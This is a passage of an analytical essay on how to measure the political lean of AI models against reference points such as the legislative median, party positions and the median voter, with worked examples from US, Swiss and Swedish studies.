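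In *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025) tried to measure refusal and political leaning separately. They wrote 105 political statements, collected free-text responses, and had another model sort each response into four levels of agreement or "prefer not to answer". Then they fitted two item response models. One predicts refusals using the formula for a yes vote. The other places the remaining answers on a left–right scale, allowing for degrees of agreement. They also trained left-wing and right-wing versions of two language models for comparison.

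The ordinary version of GPT-3.5 avoided answering 92.55% of the time, and a small Llama model did so 55.02% of the time. The left-wing and right-wing versions of GPT-3.5 refused less than 2% of the time. Wachter and colleagues conclude that ordinary models are less partisan than earlier studies suggested. They are right that forcing an answer can create a position that users would rarely see. But a refusal rate of 92.55% leaves only about eight answers out of 105, which is weak evidence about any political lean in the answers the model does give. Their scale also isn't based on a human population, so its middle is a point between two specially trained sets of models rather than a political center. These models are old, and newer ones may refuse far less. Measuring refusals separately is still useful because a developer can report the refusal rate alongside the position.

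### Fitting the scale with or without the assistant

Researchers can use projection, which means fitting the scale on people alone and then scoring the assistant on it. They hold every cutpoint and discrimination fixed and find the position that makes the assistant's answers most probable. Suppose that three items have b = 2 and cutpoints at −1, 0 and 1, and that the assistant answers yes, yes and no. Its best-fitting position is about 0.55. If it instead refuses the item at 1 and the researchers drop that item, both remaining answers are yes, so the best-fitting position is infinitely far to the right and only a prior can keep the estimate finite.

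Alternatively, researchers can include the assistant when they fit the scale. Aldahoul and colleagues did this with survey data, where about 40 models among 60,000 respondents could hardly affect the result. But they also fitted their Supreme Court scale to 40 models and 16 justices together. Because the models outnumbered the justices, their answers strongly influenced the cutpoints.

Including assistants when computing the center can move it toward them. In the example of a parliament with members at −1.2, −0.9, −0.2, 0.8 and 1.5, the mean is 0 and the median is −0.2. If a researcher adds five assistants at −1 and computes the center from all ten rows, the mean moves to −0.5 and the median to −1, which makes the assistants look perfectly centrist by the median. Computing the center from people alone prevents this, though the assistants' answers still affect the cutpoints and discriminations.

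Projection is the better default for a reference point because the center stays the same whichever assistants a team tests. But it assumes that each item measures the same thing in assistants as in people. An item that separates Democrats from Republicans might separate models by how they react to a legal term, and a team using projection would score that difference as political.

### Near zero for want of a signal

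A score near zero may show only that a model didn't respond to the content of the questions. *Navigating the digital spectrum* gives an example from the Political Compass. A model that always picks the option listed first, "strongly disagree", scores 0 on the economic axis and 4.36 toward the authoritarian end of the social axis. To remove such effects, the researchers reversed the order of the options, the letters or numbers attached to them, or both, and averaged over the original and the three variants. The same model then scores 0 on both axes. The correction is right, but it makes the model look centrist even though its answers don't depend on what the questions say.

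The researchers therefore looked at individual answers. They measured how often a model's most likely answer pointed toward the libertarian left, which would happen 50% of the time by chance. Gemma 3 1B, the smallest model they tested, scored 50% on both axes. Gemma 3 27B, the largest in the same family, scored 71% on the economic axis and 70% on the social axis. When they told the larger model to be a centrist, its answers mostly became milder. It chose strong answers to economic statements 21% of the time instead of 61%, but its answers still pointed left 64% of the time.

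Another check is to assign the model a persona. Gemma 3 12B's score on the economic axis moved from −2.73 to 6.94 when the researchers asked it to play a supporter of laissez-faire economics, and to −7.42 when they asked it to play a Marxist. A model that stays near zero in every role probably isn't responding to the content of the questions.

The warning also applies to ideal points. Aldahoul and colleagues measured how evenly the models' scattered votes on Supreme Court cases split between the Republican-appointed and the Democratic-appointed justices. A coin toss would score 1.00, and the median model scored 0.99. A weak signal can also produce an ideal point far from zero if researchers don't average over different orders of the answer options. Llama 3.2 1B is among the most liberal models on the main dimension of their congressional scale, yet when the researchers shuffled the answer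 options, its votes on bills agreed with each other no better than chance (a kappa of −0.10). An assistant should pass a shuffling test before anyone calls it centrist or extreme.

### Two sets of questions in Switzerland

An assistant can pass such tests even if its position depends on the kind of item. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) compared a policy questionnaire with real referendums.

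The questionnaire was Smartvote, which Swiss voters use to compare candidates. Barmettler used 67 of its 75 questions, leaving out eight that ask respondents to divide a budget. The comparison group was 184 members of the National Council, the lower house of parliament, who had answered the questionnaire before the 2023 election. Barmettler queried 72 models in German, with arguments for and against each proposal, and kept 66 after excluding models that refused more than a quarter of the questions, one with very few answers and a duplicate. The possible answers were yes, rather yes, rather no and no, scored 100, 75, 25 and 0. Agreement between a model and a party was

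$$100\left(1-\frac{\text{mean squared difference}}{100^2}\right)$$

Barmettler also fitted principal components to the 184 members alone and projected the models onto those components. Barmettler scored missing answers as 50, the midpoint, but the models stayed well away from the center of parliament when the score was 0, 25, 75 or 100 instead.

From left to right, the six main parties are the Social Democrats, the Greens, the Green Liberals, Die Mitte ("the Centre"), the Liberals (FDP) and the Swiss People's Party. For each model, Barmettler computed a rank correlation, rho, between the parties' order and the model's agreement with them. A rho of −1 means agreement falls with every step to the right. The average for the eight leading models in the later comparison was −0.77, the usual left-leaning result. But even here the result depended on the scoring method. On the two-dimensional map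 from the principal components, which captures 66.8% of the variation among members, the models' average position was nearest to the two middle parties, the Green Liberals and Die Mitte.

Barmettler then used the official booklets for 48 federal referendums held between March 2021 and March 2026 to ask nine leading models for yes-or-no votes. The prompts were in German, French, Italian and Romansh, with three different amounts of text. The main analysis uses only the German prompts with the short summary. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 98% of those prompts, which left eight usable models. Since there were no individual members' votes to compare with, Barmettler measured how often each model matched the parties' official recommendations.

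The average rho changed from −0.77 to +0.34, but that alone doesn't establish a peak in the center, because rho measures a slope and none of the eight referendum correlations was significant. Agreement with individual parties is better evidence. Five of the eight models agreed most with Die Mitte. On Smartvote, models agreed with the Social Democrats 4 points more than with Die Mitte, but on the referendums they agreed with Die Mitte 22 points more. A model's position on Smartvote didn't predict which side it favored in the referendums (rho = −0.25, p = 0.55). An assistant could therefore be left of parliament's center on one set of Swiss items and close to a centrist party on another.

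Two models voted no on most of the 48 proposals. Grok 4.20 voted yes on three and Mistral Large on eight. Barmettler classified 23 proposals as progressive and 17 as conservative. Grok rejected 91% of the progressive ones and 94% of the conservative ones, and Mistral rejected 78% and 88%. This looks more like a bias against change, or against the word "yes", than a political lean.

The language of the prompt strongly affected some models' answers. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four languages on 97.9% of the proposals and Claude Opus 4.6 on 93.8%, but Llama 4 Maverick did so on only 58.3% and Mistral on 50%. Llama's share of yes votes was 54% in French and 94% in Italian. Mistral's was 17% in German and 82% in Romansh, but Mistral also refused 42% of the Romansh prompts, and counting those refusals as no votes would lower its Romansh share to about 48%. Gemini refused far less often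 in German when given the full booklet, while Grok refused more often in German and French when given longer texts.

The comparison has serious limits. With eight models, the test for the change in rho gave p = 0.008, the smallest value possible with that sample size, so the direction of the change is consistent but its size is uncertain. The answer scale also changed from four options to two. Barmettler points out that merging the options can't reverse a slope, but the items, dates and comparison group changed as well.

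Models may also have memorized the results. GPT-5.4 matched the public's decision on 47 of the 48 referendums (97.9%). A model that matches that many results agrees with each party almost exactly as often as that party was on the winning side, so a model that had memorized the results would appear closest to whichever party won most often. This contradicts Barmettler's argument that memorized results can't explain the shift toward the center because they don't determine which party a model agrees with. Barmettler also compared votes held before and after the models' release and found no significant drop in agreement with the public. For two of the models, this is weak evidence against memorization because there were only eight later votes each, so a single answer changes the agreement rate by 12.5 points.

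Barmettler's preferred explanation is that concrete trade-offs favor the status quo. Left-wing parties recommend change more often, so a model that becomes cautious when it sees a specific bill will agree with them less, whatever its politics. This fits the results for Grok and Mistral. But the other six models also contribute to the shift, and they were not generally cautious, since they voted yes on 45% to 65% of the proposals in German.

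The effect of text length also counts against this explanation. The Smartvote prompts included arguments for and against, while the main referendum prompts had only a summary. If trade-offs made models cautious, the full booklets should have produced more no votes. Instead, models gave the same answer at all three text lengths 81% to 96% of the time, and Grok's yes votes rose from 6% to 25% with the full text. A general bias toward the word "no" doesn't explain the German results well either, because Braun found no clear pattern of that kind in German.

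A weaker version of the explanation could still be true. A model that answers yes on half of the referendums might have answered yes to more of the same policies on Smartvote. A researcher could test this by giving the same models each policy both as a short question and as a referendum, with the same two answer options, and asking half of the time whether to reject the proposal. A model biased toward the status quo would switch from no to yes when asked whether to reject a proposal, while a model biased toward the word "no" would still answer no.

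## Legislators and parties as the reference

Political scientists developed ideal point methods largely to study legislatures, so the scales for legislators are better tested than those for any other anchor population. Voteview's *About the project* describes a public collection of every roll call in the history of Congress, which lets anyone recompute a center from the same votes. One two-dimensional Voteview scaling of the House and Senate together correctly classified 88% of 15.7 million individual votes. Guessing the more common vote on each roll call would have correctly classified about two thirds of them.

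Legislators' votes also have consequences. A senator's vote can change the law and can lead to the senator's defeat at the next election, while a survey respondent risks nothing by ticking a box. Because legislators are elected, a developer can also tell critics that voters, rather than a company, picked the people who define the center. That is an advantage even though American legislators are more extreme than the people who elect them.

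### Median, midpoint or government

The center of a legislature could be the chamber median, the midpoint between the parties' medians, or the position of the governing coalition. In a two-party chamber, the chamber median can be far from the midpoint between the parties' medians.

In a hypothetical House of 435 members, the Democrats' ideal points are evenly spaced from −0.6 to −0.1 and the Republicans' from 0.2 to 0.8. Only the number of seats each party holds changes across the table.

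| Democrats–Republicans | Chamber median | Majority party's median | Midpoint of party medians |
|---|---|---|---|
| 215–220 | 0.21 | 0.50 | 0.075 |
| 218–217 | −0.10 | −0.35 | 0.075 |
| 258–177 | −0.18 | −0.35 | 0.075 |

The chamber's median member always belongs to the majority party. When three seats change hands, the median jumps by 0.31, across the gap between the parties. The next forty seats move it by only 0.08. An assistant at 0 would be to the left of the median member in the first House and to the right in the second, with the same answers. The last row resembles the House elected in November 2026, in which Democrats won at least 258 seats, according to Scripps News' *Democrats clinch House majority of at least 258 seats, largest since 1992* (2026). The House median will therefore pass from a Republican to a Democrat in January 2027.

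The midpoint between the party medians doesn't depend on how many seats each party holds, and it is easy to reproduce because Voteview publishes each party's median for every Congress. But no member of the invented House is within 0.1 of the midpoint. A party can pull the midpoint toward itself by becoming more extreme. If the Republican median moved from 0.5 to 0.7, the midpoint would move from 0.075 to 0.175. The choice between median and midpoint matters more as the parties separate, and *Polarization lost* (2022) reports that polarization in both chambers is at an all-time high on NOMINATE scores.

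The majority party's median is an alternative to the chamber median as a political center because policy may end up there. Black's theorem supports the chamber median only if members can vote on any alternative. If the majority party's leaders keep some alternatives off the floor, a neutral reference set at the chamber median reflects what free votes would produce, but not necessarily what the country gets. Aldrich, Ramjug and Whyman (2024), in *Power and Policy in Congress*, compared the two medians using final votes on bills from 1881 to 2021. For each Congress, they formed one bare majority of members around the chamber median and another around the majority party's median, then checked how accurately each predicted who had actually voted together.

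Sweden shows how a parliament with many parties differs from one with few. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026), the full report of the study that Chalmers publicized, orders the eight parties from left to right. The seat counts come from *Den nya riksdagen efter valet* (Sveriges riksdag, 2026), the parliament's notice of the September election result.

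| Party, left to right | Seats | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Left Party | 30 | 30 |
| Green Party | 22 | 52 |
| Social Democrats | 99 | 151 |
| Center Party | 25 | 176 |
| Liberals | 19 | 195 |
| Moderates | 70 | 265 |
| Christian Democrats | 22 | 287 |
| Sweden Democrats | 62 | 349 |

The median is the 175th member, who belongs to the Center Party. This holds for any ordering that puts the first three parties to the left of the Center Party and the last four to its right. The median can move after an election, but a small change in seats usually moves it to a neighboring party rather than across an empty stretch of the scale.

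The governing coalition's position is much less stable. The four parties of the left bloc, including the Center Party, won 176 seats. Cole (2026) reports in *Sweden set for new right-wing government as left fumbles grip on power* that the Center Party switched sides in late November and formed a minority government with the Moderates, the Liberals and the Christian Democrats. The median member of the government parties is now a Moderate, but would have been a Social Democrat if the left bloc had governed together. The Center Party's decision moved the government's median from one side of the chamber median to the other without changing any party's seat count.

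It is also unclear which parties to count in the coalition. The new government has only 136 seats, and a political scientist whom Cole interviewed expects it to depend on the Sweden Democrats, who are officially in opposition, to pass its budget. More fundamentally, using the coalition as the reference would align an assistant with the government of the day, which most people would consider far from neutral. The chamber median is the better choice for a parliament like Sweden's.

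### Models in Congress and on the Supreme Court

Aldahoul and colleagues' congressional scale covers 1,327 members and 1,221 floor votes from 2007 onward. They asked 42 models to vote yes, vote no or abstain, then placed models and members on the same scale using W-NOMINATE, a version of NOMINATE. Most models fall between the parties on the main partisan dimension, and their positions span nearly the whole interval between the parties. GLM 5 Turbo, Qwen 3.5 35B and GPT 5.4 are among the most conservative models, and Llama 3.2 1B, Phi 3.5 MoE and Calme 3.3 3B are among the most liberal.

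A model positioned between the parties could still be left or right of center. The scale pools ten Congresses, during which control of the House changed more than once, so there is no single chamber median to compare the model with. Anyone who reports a model's distance from the median needs to specify the Congress and chamber.

The researchers also compared votes directly. For each bill in the 118th Congress, they calculated the share of Democrats who had voted the same way as the model. They averaged these shares across bills, then did the same for Republicans. Most models were about equally close to both parties, which fits the first result, but the order of the models fits less well. Llama 3.2, at the liberal end of the W-NOMINATE scale, was one of the two most Republican-leaning models by this measure. Grok was among the most Democratic-leaning, although the researchers found Grok models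 the most conservative on average in another analysis. The two measures use different sets of bills, which may explain some of the mismatch. Llama 3.2 1B's votes on bills failed the shuffling test, so neither of its placements means much.

Supreme Court justices, like legislators, cast public votes with real consequences, but they are not elected. Aldahoul and colleagues placed 16 justices and 40 models on one scale using 1,749 cases, with Antonin Scalia fixed on the right and Ruth Bader Ginsburg on the left to set its direction. All 32 models in their chart are to the left of John Roberts and Anthony Kennedy, whom the researchers describe as a moderate-conservative cluster.

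That is weaker evidence of a liberal lean than it sounds, because the typical model split its votes almost evenly between the two groups of justices. Someone who decided every case by coin toss would probably also fall between the groups, and therefore to the left of Roberts and Kennedy. Coin tossing wouldn't explain the models that lie further left than Ketanji Brown Jackson, but the four that the researchers name are all small.

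The scale also looks doubtful. It places Kennedy, for years the Court's swing vote, further right than Neil Gorsuch, which would surprise most people who follow the Court. And 305 of the 1,749 cases have no recorded votes by individual justices, so their cutpoints come entirely from the models' answers. Fitting the scale to the justices alone, on the 1,444 cases with recorded votes, would be a better test.

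### Eight parties in Sweden

Bruinsma and colleagues compared models with parties without fitting a scale. They took 97 of their 107 proposals from three Swedish voting advice applications, websites that match users with parties. The applications record each party's position as −2 (completely disagree), −1, 1 or 2 (completely agree). A grading model scored each text from −2 (only arguments against the proposal) to 2 (only arguments for), and a tested model's average score is its position on the proposal. The placement uses only the third of the 148,000 texts whose prompts didn't ask for a particular side. If b is a model's position on proposal i and p is a party's, the distance between them is

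$$D = \frac{1}{97}\sum_{i=1}^{97}|b_i-p_i|$$

These are the distances for three of the six models and five of the eight parties:

| Model | Left Party | Social Democrats | Center Party | Moderates | Sweden Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 1.72 | 1.48 | 1.54 | 1.60 | 1.72 |
| GPT | 1.78 | 1.52 | 1.52 | 1.56 | 1.68 |
| Grok | 1.92 | 1.49 | 1.66 | 1.49 | 1.57 |

All six models are closest to the Social Democrats, but Grok is almost as close to the Moderates and GPT to the Center Party. After correction for multiple comparisons, no model was closer to one party than to another by a statistically significant margin. That supports the claim that no model follows one party's line. Chalmers University of Technology goes further in its summary, placing the models in "the middle of Swedish politics", but the Social Democrats are a center-left party, with 52 members of parliament to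 their left and 198 to their right.

The distance formula also makes neutral text look moderate. Parties never have a position of 0, so a model that wrote balanced text about everything would be between 1 and 2 away from every party, and every distance in the study is in that range. The model's nearest party would be whichever one most often chose "agree" or "disagree" over the "completely" options. GPT, whose texts were mostly neutral on 77 of the 107 proposals, may be near the middle for this reason alone.

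A tendency to argue for whatever the prompt mentions would have a similar effect. The researchers' example of a neutral prompt is "Write an argumentative essay on why Sweden should adopt the Euro", which already invites an argument for one side. With such prompts, no model wrote mostly against any of the 107 proposals. Apart from Grok, the models averaged +0.83 on introducing a third legal gender and +0.79 on repealing the Gender Recognition Act, although these proposals are politically opposite. Suppose a party completely agrees with half of the proposals and completely disagrees with the other half. A model that scores +0.8 on everything is 1.2 away from the party on the first half and 2.8 away on the second, for an average of 2. A model that scores 0 on everything is also 2 away on average.

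The evidence that Grok differs from the other models is stronger, because all six received the same prompts. Grok was more conservative than the others on two proposals that point in opposite directions, scoring −0.46 on the third legal gender and +1.92 on repealing the Gender Recognition Act. On requiring health and education staff to report undocumented migrants, it scored +1.22, while the others averaged −0.03. It was also more supportive of prison sentences for children (+1.40 against +0.63). Much of this is not visible in Grok's overall distances from the parties, which is a good reason to report positions by issue as well as in total.

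### Bills that leaders choose and parties enforce

Party leaders largely decide which bills come to a vote, and they have reason to avoid bills that would split their party. This can make an assistant that tends to vote yes look partisan. Suppose a chamber holds 100 votes, 80 on bills that only the majority party supports and 20 on bills that both parties support. An assistant that always votes yes agrees with the majority party 100 times and with the minority party 20 times. If the other party wins control and sets a similar agenda, the same assistant will appear to favor that party instead. This may be why Llama 3.2 looked Republican on the bills of the 118th Congress, when Republicans controlled the House. The prompt listed "Yay" first, and the model's votes on bills depended heavily on the order of the options.

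An ideal point model handles part of this problem because it fits each bill separately, so an agenda full of conservative bills doesn't by itself make the members look conservative. Researchers can offset a tendency to say yes by including years in which each party controlled the chamber, as Aldahoul and colleagues did. But if leaders of both parties avoid an issue and it never comes to a vote, roll calls can't provide a center for it.

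Party discipline raises the further worry that votes don't reveal what members think. Saunders, in *Watch Congress Evolve in Two and a Half Minutes*, reports that party-unity votes, in which most members of one party oppose most members of the other, made up a larger share of roll calls in 2025 than in any year since counting began in 1953. Aldahoul and colleagues provide a measure of discipline for individual members. They scored each vote as +1 if the member sided with most of the party and −1 otherwise. If p is the share of votes against the party, the variance of these scores is

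$$4p(1-p)$$

The median variance in Congress was 0.19, so the typical member broke with the party on only about 5% of votes. We can't tell from the votes how much of this party loyalty is conviction and how much is pressure.

This matters less for an anchor population than it would in a study of the members themselves. Elections are mostly a choice between parties, and a party's public position is arguably a better reference point than its members' private doubts.

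Party discipline does more harm to measurement in the space between the parties. If every Democrat in the invented House supports a bill and every Republican opposes it, any cutpoint between −0.1 and 0.2 separates the parties perfectly, and with a high enough discrimination all of these cutpoints fit equally well. The program's assumptions then determine where the cutpoints go, and an assistant that sides with each party on half of such bills will land near them. Members who break ranks help locate the cutpoints. For example, Gerrish and Blei found that an ideal point model misclassified 31 of 408 votes on one bill from 2009–2010. When such votes are rare, though, a researcher can confidently place an assistant between the parties but can't say how close it is to the midpoint. In a polarized two-party chamber, the whole interval between the parties is therefore easier to defend as a center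 than any single point in it.

The objection that applies most directly to assistants is that scattered votes on unclear bill texts can look moderate. Aldahoul and colleagues describe the models as splitting about evenly between the parties on both bills and court cases, but their figures support this better for cases than for bills. The median variance of 0.99 on cases corresponds to a split of 45 to 55, but the median of 0.66 on bills corresponds to about 21 to 79. The typical model therefore seems to have sided with one party on roughly four bills out of five. (That share may be inflated if it includes bills that both parties supported, since a yes then matches both.)

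Models do much better with politicians' names. *Measurement in the Age of LLMs* (2023) asked GPT-3.5, now a very old model, to place the senators of 2015–2016 on an ideological scale. The results corresponded closely to NOMINATE scores, with Bernie Sanders furthest left. Researchers could therefore add each bill's sponsors to the prompt, since members of Congress also have this information. The models' votes would probably scatter less. But a model might then be reacting to the names rather than the policy, and users often ask about a policy without mentioning any politicians.

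After recording a model's votes on a set of bills, researchers could separately ask it which party mostly supported each bill. They could then compare its votes on the bills where it named the right party with its votes on the rest. If the model looks moderate only on the bills where it named the wrong party, its score is not evidence that it holds moderate positions.

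## Voters as the reference

Legislators get their authority from voters, so a developer who wants a democratic center can estimate it from voters directly. A representative survey counts every respondent equally, whichever party they support, and party leaders don't choose its questions. The public also includes the people who use assistants, few of whom are legislators.

The median voter's position should be steadier than the median legislator's. In a closely divided House, a few seats can move the median across the empty stretch between the parties. Chris Tausanovitch, a political scientist at UCLA, says the public has no such gap. The Los Angeles Times' *Political moderates are having their moment* (2022) quotes him as saying that "the most common place to be is in the middle". Because many people are close to the median, a small change in the sample moves it only slightly.

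### Who counts as a voter

"Voters" can mean all adults, registered voters or the people who actually voted, and these groups can have different medians. If 100 adults are lined up from left to right by their political views, their median is between the 50th and the 51st. If all 50 people in the right half vote but only 30 in the left half do, the median among voters is between the 60th and 61st adults, even though nobody's views have changed.

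Abstention moves the median only if it is more common on one side than the other. *Moderates* (Fowler, Hill and colleagues, 2023) cites research that self-described moderates are less politically active on average. Counting only people who vote would therefore reduce the share of moderates, which makes the median less stable but doesn't by itself move it left or right.

All adults seem a better reference for an assistant than actual voters. Voters decide elections, but people who don't vote still live under the laws and use assistants. Turnout also changes from one election to the next, and a center based on voters would move with it. Registered voters are a weak compromise because registration depends on local rules.

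Survey weights can move the median in the same way as turnout. If too few young people answer, analysts give more weight to those who do. A published median should come with its weights, because another team can't reproduce it without them.

For an assistant used worldwide, a developer could pool voters from all countries or compute a separate median for each country. The most populous countries would dominate a pooled median, and many questions about American gun law or Swedish schools make no sense elsewhere. Separate medians are easier to defend, but the developer then has to decide which one applies to a user who hasn't said where they live.

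### The models among American survey respondents

Aldahoul and colleagues compared models with voters using the Cooperative Election Study, a large academic survey of American adults. They took 46 policy questions from the 2022 edition, which about 60,000 people answered, and put them to 41 models. They call all the respondents "voters", although the survey also interviews people who don't vote. Principal component analysis then reduced each set of answers to one score, with negative numbers on the Democratic side.

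Every model had a negative score. Respondents who called themselves strong Democrats averaged about −3, and strong Republicans averaged +4.2. GPT-4o, GLM 5 Turbo, Nemotron 3 120B and Gemma 27B were well to the left of the average strong Democrat. Even the most conservative models, which included Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Claude 4.5 Haiku, were only slightly to the right of the average weak Democrat.

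Individual models' placements should be read with some caution. GLM 5 Turbo is among the most liberal models on the voter scale but among the most conservative on the congressional scale. When the researchers reworded the voter prompt, the model gave a clear answer to only 19% of the items.

A negative score also doesn't mean quite what it seems to. Principal component scores normally have their zero at the average respondent, so the models are left of the mean, which may not be where the median is. The researchers also provide a second scale that is easier to interpret. If z is a score on the original scale, the rescaled position is

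$$s=\frac{z-z_D}{z_R-z_D}$$

where z_D and z_R are the averages for strong Democrats and strong Republicans. A position of 0 is then the average strong Democrat and 1 the average strong Republican. The midpoint between the two groups is 0.50, and the average respondent, at z = 0, is at about 0.42.

Aldahoul and colleagues put the median voter near 0.30, well to the left of the midpoint. Their supplement lists a separate median for each of eight issues in 2022:

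| Issue | Median respondent |
|---|---|
| Climate | 0.14 |
| Executive orders | 0.17 |
| Government spending | 0.25 |
| Abortion | 0.26 |
| Gun control | 0.33 |
| Healthcare | 0.39 |
| Police | 0.43 |
| Immigration | 0.44 |

These eight medians average 0.30, so the figure appears to summarize issue scores rather than describe the median of people's overall scores, which the supplement doesn't list. The two can differ. If three people each score 0 on two of three issues and 0.9 on the other, and that other issue is different for each person, the median on every issue is 0 but each person's average is 0.3.

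The nine issue medians for 2024 also average 0.30, but without Supreme Court topics, where the median is 0.98, the other eight average only about 0.2. Most models' scores on Supreme Court topics take one of a few values, such as −1.51, −0.22 and 0.98, which suggests that the category contains very few questions. With so few yes-or-no questions, a small change in opinion could make the median jump from one possible score to the next.

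The overall median is therefore uncertain, but every issue median in the 2022 table is to the left of 0.50, the midpoint between strong partisans. The choice of center can change whether a developer describes a model as centrist or left-leaning. GPT 5.4 scored 0.33 on gun control, which is exactly at the median respondent but clearly to the left of the midpoint. A developer who moved the model to 0.50 to make it more balanced would move it away from the median respondent.

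The scale also depends on the choice of questions. Policing and government spending have eight items each, and immigration has four. A survey with more immigration questions would give a somewhat different scale, and perhaps a different median person.

### What people in the middle think

The first principal component explains 32% of the variation in the answers, so the left–right scale doesn't capture most of the differences between respondents. The median respondent gives about 73% of answers on one side and 27% on the other, by the variance measure that Aldahoul and colleagues also used for Congress. Political scientists agree that such mixtures are common but disagree about what they mean.

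Fowler and colleagues think that most people with middling scores really are centrists. A centrist might oppose raising the minimum wage to $20 an hour and also oppose lowering it to $5. The first answer counts as conservative and the second as liberal, but both follow from wanting a wage in between. Fowler and colleagues tried to separate centrists from respondents who answer at random and from those with genuine views that don't fit the left–right scale. They mainly used surveys of more than 280,000 Americans from 2012 to 2018.

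The model gives each kind of respondent a different probability of saying yes to a question. For people who fit the scale, the probability comes from the usual item response formula. For people with real views that don't fit the scale, it is a fixed number λ for each question, the same for everyone in the group. For people who answer at random, it is 0.5. The program works out which description makes a person's whole set of answers most probable. If someone answers 20 questions, random answering gives any particular set of answers a probability of about one in a million. If the scale predicts each of those answers with probability 0.8, the set has a probability of about one in 87, so the person almost certainly wasn't guessing.

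Fowler and colleagues estimate that almost three quarters of Americans fit the scale and that about one in five have genuine views that don't. They checked the model against a 2010 survey that asked about abolishing the minimum wage and about raising it to $15. The people the model classified as moderates were the most likely to reject both. This gives the model some support, but the federal minimum was then $7.25, so the people who rejected both include anyone who wanted $10, which was hardly a centrist position at the time.

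In *Approaches to Studying Policy Representation* (2015), David Broockman, a political scientist at Berkeley, argues that many apparent moderates hold strong views that cancel out when averaged. He offered respondents seven concrete policies on each of 12 issues, numbered from left to right. Policy 3 was the typical Democratic position, policy 5 was the typical Republican one, and policies 1, 2, 6 and 7 were more extreme than the positions of most politicians in either party. On the typical issue, about 30% of respondents chose one of the two most left-wing policies. Almost nobody's average across all 12 issues was that far left, because the same people chose conservative policies on other issues.

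In a reply also titled *Moderates*, Broockman and Lauderdale (2025) note that only 18% of respondents chose a policy between the two parties' positions on the typical issue. People with mixed views were no more likely to choose one than consistent liberals or conservatives. These figures depend on how the researchers wrote the seven policy options, which Broockman acknowledges could be improved.

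The reply mainly criticizes the statistical model. The model uses one set of λ values for everyone whose genuine views don't fit the scale. Those values can't describe both a group that is left-wing on economics and conservative on social issues and a group with the opposite views. The model can fit one of these groups, and it tends to place the other in the middle of the left–right scale. In one test, Broockman and Lauderdale simulated 5,000 people whose views in each of 15 policy areas were unrelated to their views in the others. The model classified three quarters of them as fitting the scale, and it was especially likely to classify them as moderates.

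This criticism seems right, and it removes much of the support for the three-quarters estimate. But it doesn't show that genuine centrists are rare. The usual surveys ask yes-or-no questions, which can't record a moderate view, so neither side can use them to establish how common genuine centrists are.

Another possibility is that many people in the middle have no real opinions. *Non-ideology in U.S. Politics* (Morris, 2026) points out that random answers average out to the middle of a scale. Morris asked 2,038 Americans to describe their ideal political party in a few words. The largest group, 38%, wanted a party focused on affordability, and few described a centrist one. Strength In Numbers (2026) reports that the firm Blue Rose Research repeated the exercise with thousands of people and found that most self-described moderates didn't want a centrist party either.

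But someone who wants lower prices may still have a firm opinion on abortion when a survey asks about it. Morris's results show that many people don't describe their politics in terms of left and right, which is weaker than showing that they answer policy questions at random. In the minimum-wage comparison, Fowler and colleagues classified only 10 of 770 respondents as inattentive. (People willing to answer that survey's 133 policy questions were probably more attentive than most.)

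Asking the same people again helps to separate real opinions from guesses. Broockman and Lauderdale describe a model of the form

$$y = b(x-c)+\nu+\varepsilon$$

where y is one person's answer on one issue. The first term is what the person's left–right position predicts. The second, ν, is a departure from that prediction that persists when the survey repeats the question, such as a conservative's lasting support for abortion rights. The third, ε, changes from one survey to the next. They cite an earlier study that found that left–right ideology accounts for only about 25% of the stable variation in opinion. So a good deal of what the scale treats as noise is probably real opinion.

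The dispute matters because each account gives the median voter a different meaning:

- If most people in the middle are settled centrists, the median score describes policies that many people actually want. An assistant can copy it by taking moderate positions on most questions.
- If they have no opinions, the median may represent nobody's view. Suppose 35% of respondents lean left, 25% lean right and 40% answer at random on a balanced set of questions. The median respondent is then probably one of those answering at random. An assistant that explained the issue without taking a side would arguably represent this person better than one that took a moderate position.
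- If their strong views cancel out, the median score doesn't determine what the assistant should say about anything. A model that is far left on healthcare and far right on policing could match it, and so could a model with the opposite views.

The evidence suggests that the public includes all of these kinds of people, but nobody has measured their proportions well. A developer who wants to copy the median voter should therefore use a separate median for each issue, measured with questions that offer moderate answers and a "don't know" option. These medians are useful whichever account is closest to the truth, but the overall score is a good guide only if the first account is.

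### The median voter can disagree with the majority

Even if everyone has firm opinions, an assistant can't always match both the typical voter and the majority on each issue. Suppose that 60% of voters are on the liberal side of each of five issues, and that a person's view on one issue reveals nothing about their view on another. The share of voters who are liberal on exactly k issues is

$$\binom{5}{k}\,0.6^k\,0.4^{5-k}$$

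| Liberal positions | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of voters | 1% | 8% | 23% | 35% | 26% | 8% |

The median voter is liberal on three of the five issues, but each issue has a liberal majority. An assistant that always sided with the majority would score further left than 92% of voters. To match the median voter's score, it would have to oppose the majority on two issues, and the score doesn't determine which two.

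Broockman makes the same point with a member of Congress who represents five voters. On each of five issues, most of the voters want a liberal vote, and the member casts one. The member looks more liberal on an ideological scale than every constituent, although each vote was what most of them wanted.

The way ideal points are scored weakens a common argument for preferring voters to legislators, which is that studies placing both on one scale usually find legislators more extreme. A legislator who takes mildly conservative positions on everything gets the most conservative score possible, while a voter who is far left on one issue and far right on another gets a score in the middle. When Broockman compared policies instead of scores, citizens' choices were no more moderate than legislators' in many areas.

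The gap between median and majority depends on how strongly opinions on different issues correlate. If a single left–right position determined every answer, the same 60% would be liberal on all five issues, the median voter would be one of them, and the gap would disappear. The real public is somewhere between the two cases. Some of the models' apparent lean could therefore come from agreeing with liberal majorities on many separate questions. Researchers could test this by counting how often each model's answers match those of most respondents.

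Siding with every majority has a drawback of its own, because majority positions may not fit together. Imagine three voters and a government budget:

| | Cut taxes? | Keep spending? | Avoid new debt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | yes | yes | no |
| Voter 2 | yes | no | yes |
| Voter 3 | no | yes | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes |

Each voter's plan is possible, but a government that starts with a balanced budget can't do all three things the majority wants. An assistant that copied the majority on each question would contradict itself as soon as a user asked for a complete budget.

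For most uses, the issue-by-issue reference is still better. People usually ask an assistant about one policy at a time, and a user who asks about the minimum wage gains nothing if the assistant offsets a lean on that issue with an opposite lean on immigration. When policies involve trade-offs, as in budgets, surveys should ask respondents about them as a package.

### Ignorance, wording and minorities

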